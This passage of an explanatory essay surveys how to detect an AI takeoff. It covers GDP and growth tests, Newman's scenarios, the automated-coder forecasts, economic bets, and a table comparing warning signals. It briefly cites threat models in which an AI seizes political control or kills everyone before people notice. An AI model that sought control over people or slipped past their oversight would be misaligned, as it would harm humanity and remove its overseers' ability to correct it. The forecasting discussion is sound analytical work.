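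He considers the objection that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure, but he would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else. He proposes to call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, smaller accidents have given warning, many different AI systems exist, people are widely alarmed, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. A takeoff could meet these conditions even if annual growth went from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. It could also fail them even if output passed Christiano's test. For instance, a single AI might cost $10,000 per hour of thought and gain political control long before it was cheap enough to change the economy.

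Another objection is that AI would make a lot of money before it took control of anything. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and says the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than GDP. Forum commenters also suggested watching Google's share price and forecasting platforms.

The hardest objection for him to answer is that there are many more ways to be useful than to seize control, so some growth should come first. He replies that faster growth might require AI to automate 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable might already have the skills for at least one of his scenarios. His reply depends on the 30% figure, which is a guess. If automating 10% of tasks were enough to raise growth visibly, and seizing control required far rarer skills, Christiano's order, with growth first, would be right.

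In a later discussion, Christiano gave slow takeoff a 70% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it even less likely. In the future he considered most likely, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, without any warning in economic statistics.

A report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) instead measures takeoff by ability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure excludes the time firms take to adopt the technology, but it requires someone to judge what AI could do in jobs where nobody has tried it.

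### Newman's two scenarios

Early in 2025, Steve Newman tried to find signs that the public could check. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he found believable. He defined AGI as AI that could replace people, at a competitive cost, in more than 95% of economic activity.

In the slow scenario, AI keeps setting records on problems with clear answers but struggles with messy work, so its effect on productivity is limited. Researchers at AI companies work only about twice as fast with it. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the world is otherwise recognisable.

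In the fast scenario, AI systems generate their own training data and run huge numbers of experiments. Computing power can then substitute for both data and talent, and each advance helps produce the next. Newman still thought AGI was unlikely before the end of 2028, because it seemed to need several breakthroughs as important as reasoning models.

| Newman's sign of a fast path | State in late 2026 |
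|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, including on work without clear answers | Partly: near-perfect scores in research mathematics, poor results on METR's open-ended tasks |
| Agents carry out tasks lasting hours | Partly: OpenAI's agents complete 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters | Partly: revenue has grown very fast, but national productivity has not clearly changed |
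| A larger model brings a broad jump in ability | Probably: Claude Mythos Preview, some months later than he had hoped |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Yes: up 84% in a year at four companies |
| At least one fundamental breakthrough a year | Unclear |

In his fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026. The record is mixed but looks more like that scenario than his slow one, in which AI has particular difficulty with problems that take people more than a few hours. METR's week-long tasks are hard to reconcile with the slow scenario, but the weak results on open-ended work fit it well.

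One breakthrough Newman wanted was continuous learning, where a system gets better at a job by doing it. In June 2026, *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) still listed learning and memory among the problems that could hold AI back. Newman also wanted AI to become harder to trick, which is difficult to judge from test scores because attackers change their methods too.

Newman chose the two scenarios as extremes, so we should expect a mixed record if the truth lies between them. He also thought outsiders might not be able to see the most important sign, how much AI accelerates AI research. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has partly made this visible. Its estimate that progress there has doubled is stronger evidence than researchers working twice as fast would be, because in the slow scenario harder problems offset part of their extra speed.

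### Three ways to forecast an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, combines three of these measures in a numerical model to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first relied on METR's time horizons. One of its members commented under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be significantly better, and that revenue might also work. By the summer the group had added both measures.

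The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon of an automated coder. Time horizons are easier to measure than the coding speed-up and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards.

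The group gives the most weight to the coding speed-up, which is programmers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, that puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

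| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |

The other rows use figures that the group also discusses. METR found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The doubling time is also uncertain, because the group compares that survey's geometric mean with a figure of 1.25 from an earlier survey, which was the median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code.

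A reader of the update raised a more basic problem, which is that AI could make programmers much faster without being able to replace them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the other 5%, programmers would be 20 times as fast. But a company that lost its programmers could finish nothing, while one that lost its AI would only return to its old speed. It would keep the programmers, so AI would not count as an automated coder. A speed-up of 20 is strong evidence only if AI can also do the remaining 5%.

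**Revenue.** The third method assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue will keep rising tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses a guess at how much revenue an automated coder would bring. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and its growth rate can change abruptly. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter early in 2026, a pace of about 80-fold a year. Its third-quarter accounts show 47% growth for the quarter, a pace of 4.7-fold a year.

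The three methods gave quite similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for a little more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group admits they may have leaned towards their existing views. One of them looked at results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his parameters for it.

The methods differ more in how the latest news affects their forecasts. The group's central assumption was that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, so Anthropic's third quarter suggests a slightly later date. The newest time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, give little reason to expect a later date. A new survey of programmers could make the most heavily weighted method's date earlier or later.

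The group also checks its forecasts against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder that the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

One member of the group, Brendan, lowered his results from the model to allow for unknown problems. He cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All the forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technology allows, so they could be wrong if a government slowed AI down, even if all the trends held.

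Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to *AI 2027*, gives later dates for a broader milestone. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also allows for a "diffusion gap" before AI does half of that work, and gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years. For comparison, personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs. On his estimates, mass automation could come a decade after the AI that makes it possible, which would make employment a late signal.

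### deBoer's wager

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics because he thinks terms such as AGI are too vague and let people keep changing the test (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). DeBoer set 17 conditions and would lose if any one of them failed. *zeshen's Shortform* lists all of them, including the following thresholds.

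| Measure | deBoer loses if | Average yearly change this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | It is above 18% | |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | It is below 68% | |
| Jobs in professional and business services | They fall by more than 35% | −13% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | They fall by more than 45% | −18% |
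| Median household income relative to the mean | It falls by more than 40% | −16% |
| Real GDP | It rises by more than 35% or falls by more than 30% | +11% or −11% |
| Labour productivity | It grows by more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | +6% over three years |

Alexander did not take the bet on these terms. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036.

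Current employment figures are far from the thresholds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, described American unemployment as low in June and saw nothing especially unusual in most economic data, although he compared the calm to the scenes in *Jaws* before the shark appears. The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is the fall in young workers' jobs in exposed occupations in Stanford's payroll data. Three years at the current pace would remove 11% of those jobs. Total employment in the same occupations has still grown, so deBoer could win comfortably even if AI caused the whole decline among the young.

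Household income would be even less useful as a warning. The Census Bureau publishes it each autumn, so the figures for 2028 will appear after the bet ends.

DeBoer said he found it hard to choose thresholds that an ordinary disaster would not cross. He set the unemployment limit at 18% because the rate had reached 15% during the pandemic. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (2025) records a smaller bet on whether American unemployment will be below 8% in 2027. That bet has the same problem, and a commenter there accepted that a recession unrelated to AI could decide it.

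DeBoer's limits are wide. The economy could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking his GDP limit. But he would also lose if any single occupational category lost half its jobs. If that includes narrow occupations, such as interpreters and translators, he could lose even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed.

In February, traders in a play-money market, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, gave deBoer a 61% chance. Kling estimated about 60%, leaving aside the occupational condition, but expected many or all of the thresholds to be crossed within six to eight years. Traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* thought the occupational condition was less likely to hold than the productivity or GDP conditions, giving it a 71% chance, compared with 78% for productivity and 86% for GDP. If the conditions were independent,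 those three alone would leave deBoer a 48% chance. The higher overall figure suggests that traders expected several conditions to fail together or not at all, though small play-money markets are often inconsistent.

A bet from August 2026 is a cleaner test. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has one condition, that American real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in some quarter before the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that this will happen, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if statisticians later include AI systems in the population.

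The bet is fair at these odds if the chance of such growth is 20%. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so 20% lies between their views and is nobody's stated forecast. An economy growing by 15% a year would double in about five years, slightly too slowly for Christiano's test. The bet would therefore detect an economic singularity fairly early, but by Kokotajlo's argument that could still be too late to matter.

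### The signals side by side

The table is ordered on the assumption that AI transforms AI research before the wider economy. If Christiano is right, output would start to accelerate well before the most powerful systems exist, and the last row would move up. In Kokotajlo's scenarios, people could lose control before the signals in the lower rows changed at all. Market prices are the earliest signal only if investors expect the transition.

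| Signal | Expected order | Risk of a false alarm | Who can observe it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Before the transition, if investors foresee it | High for a rise of one or two points, lower for a very large rise | Anyone, daily | 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for 30 years in November 2026 |
| Bond yields around AI releases | Before, if investors foresee it | High, and the direction is disputed | Researchers, after many releases | Average fall of about 0.1 points, 2022 to 2025 |
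| Share prices | Before, if investors foresee it | High: earlier booms looked similar | Anyone, daily | Near dot-com valuations in July 2026; large technology shares fell after third-quarter results |
| AI investment | Before or early | High: companies can overbuild | Anyone, quarterly | Over $210 billion at four companies in the third quarter of 2026 |
| AI R&D automation | First | Medium: AI can help a lot without a self-sustaining loop | AI companies and the auditors they admit | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026; METR estimates that progress there has doubled |
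| Time horizons and capability indices | Early | Medium: tests favour tasks with checkable answers | Testers first, then the public | About a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months |
| Single capability milestones | Early | High: narrow skill can be enough | Anyone | ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 nearly solved in September 2026 |
| AI companies' revenue | Early to middle | Medium: a useful product is enough | Investors, quarterly | Anthropic up 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second |
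| Social symptoms and declarations | Any time | Very high | Anyone | Altman in June 2025 and Musk in January 2026 declared that it had begun |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Middle to late | High: recessions and remote work also matter | Payroll firms and statisticians | Down 3.8% a year at ages 22 to 25, up 1.1% a year at all ages |
| Capital's share of income | Late and gradual | High: profits and old trends also raise it | Statisticians | Graded strong by Stanford, but on a long-standing trend |
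| Growth of output and productivity | Last | High for a small rise, very low for sustained growth of 20% a year | Anyone, months later and with revisions | Graded neutral by Stanford in July 2026 |
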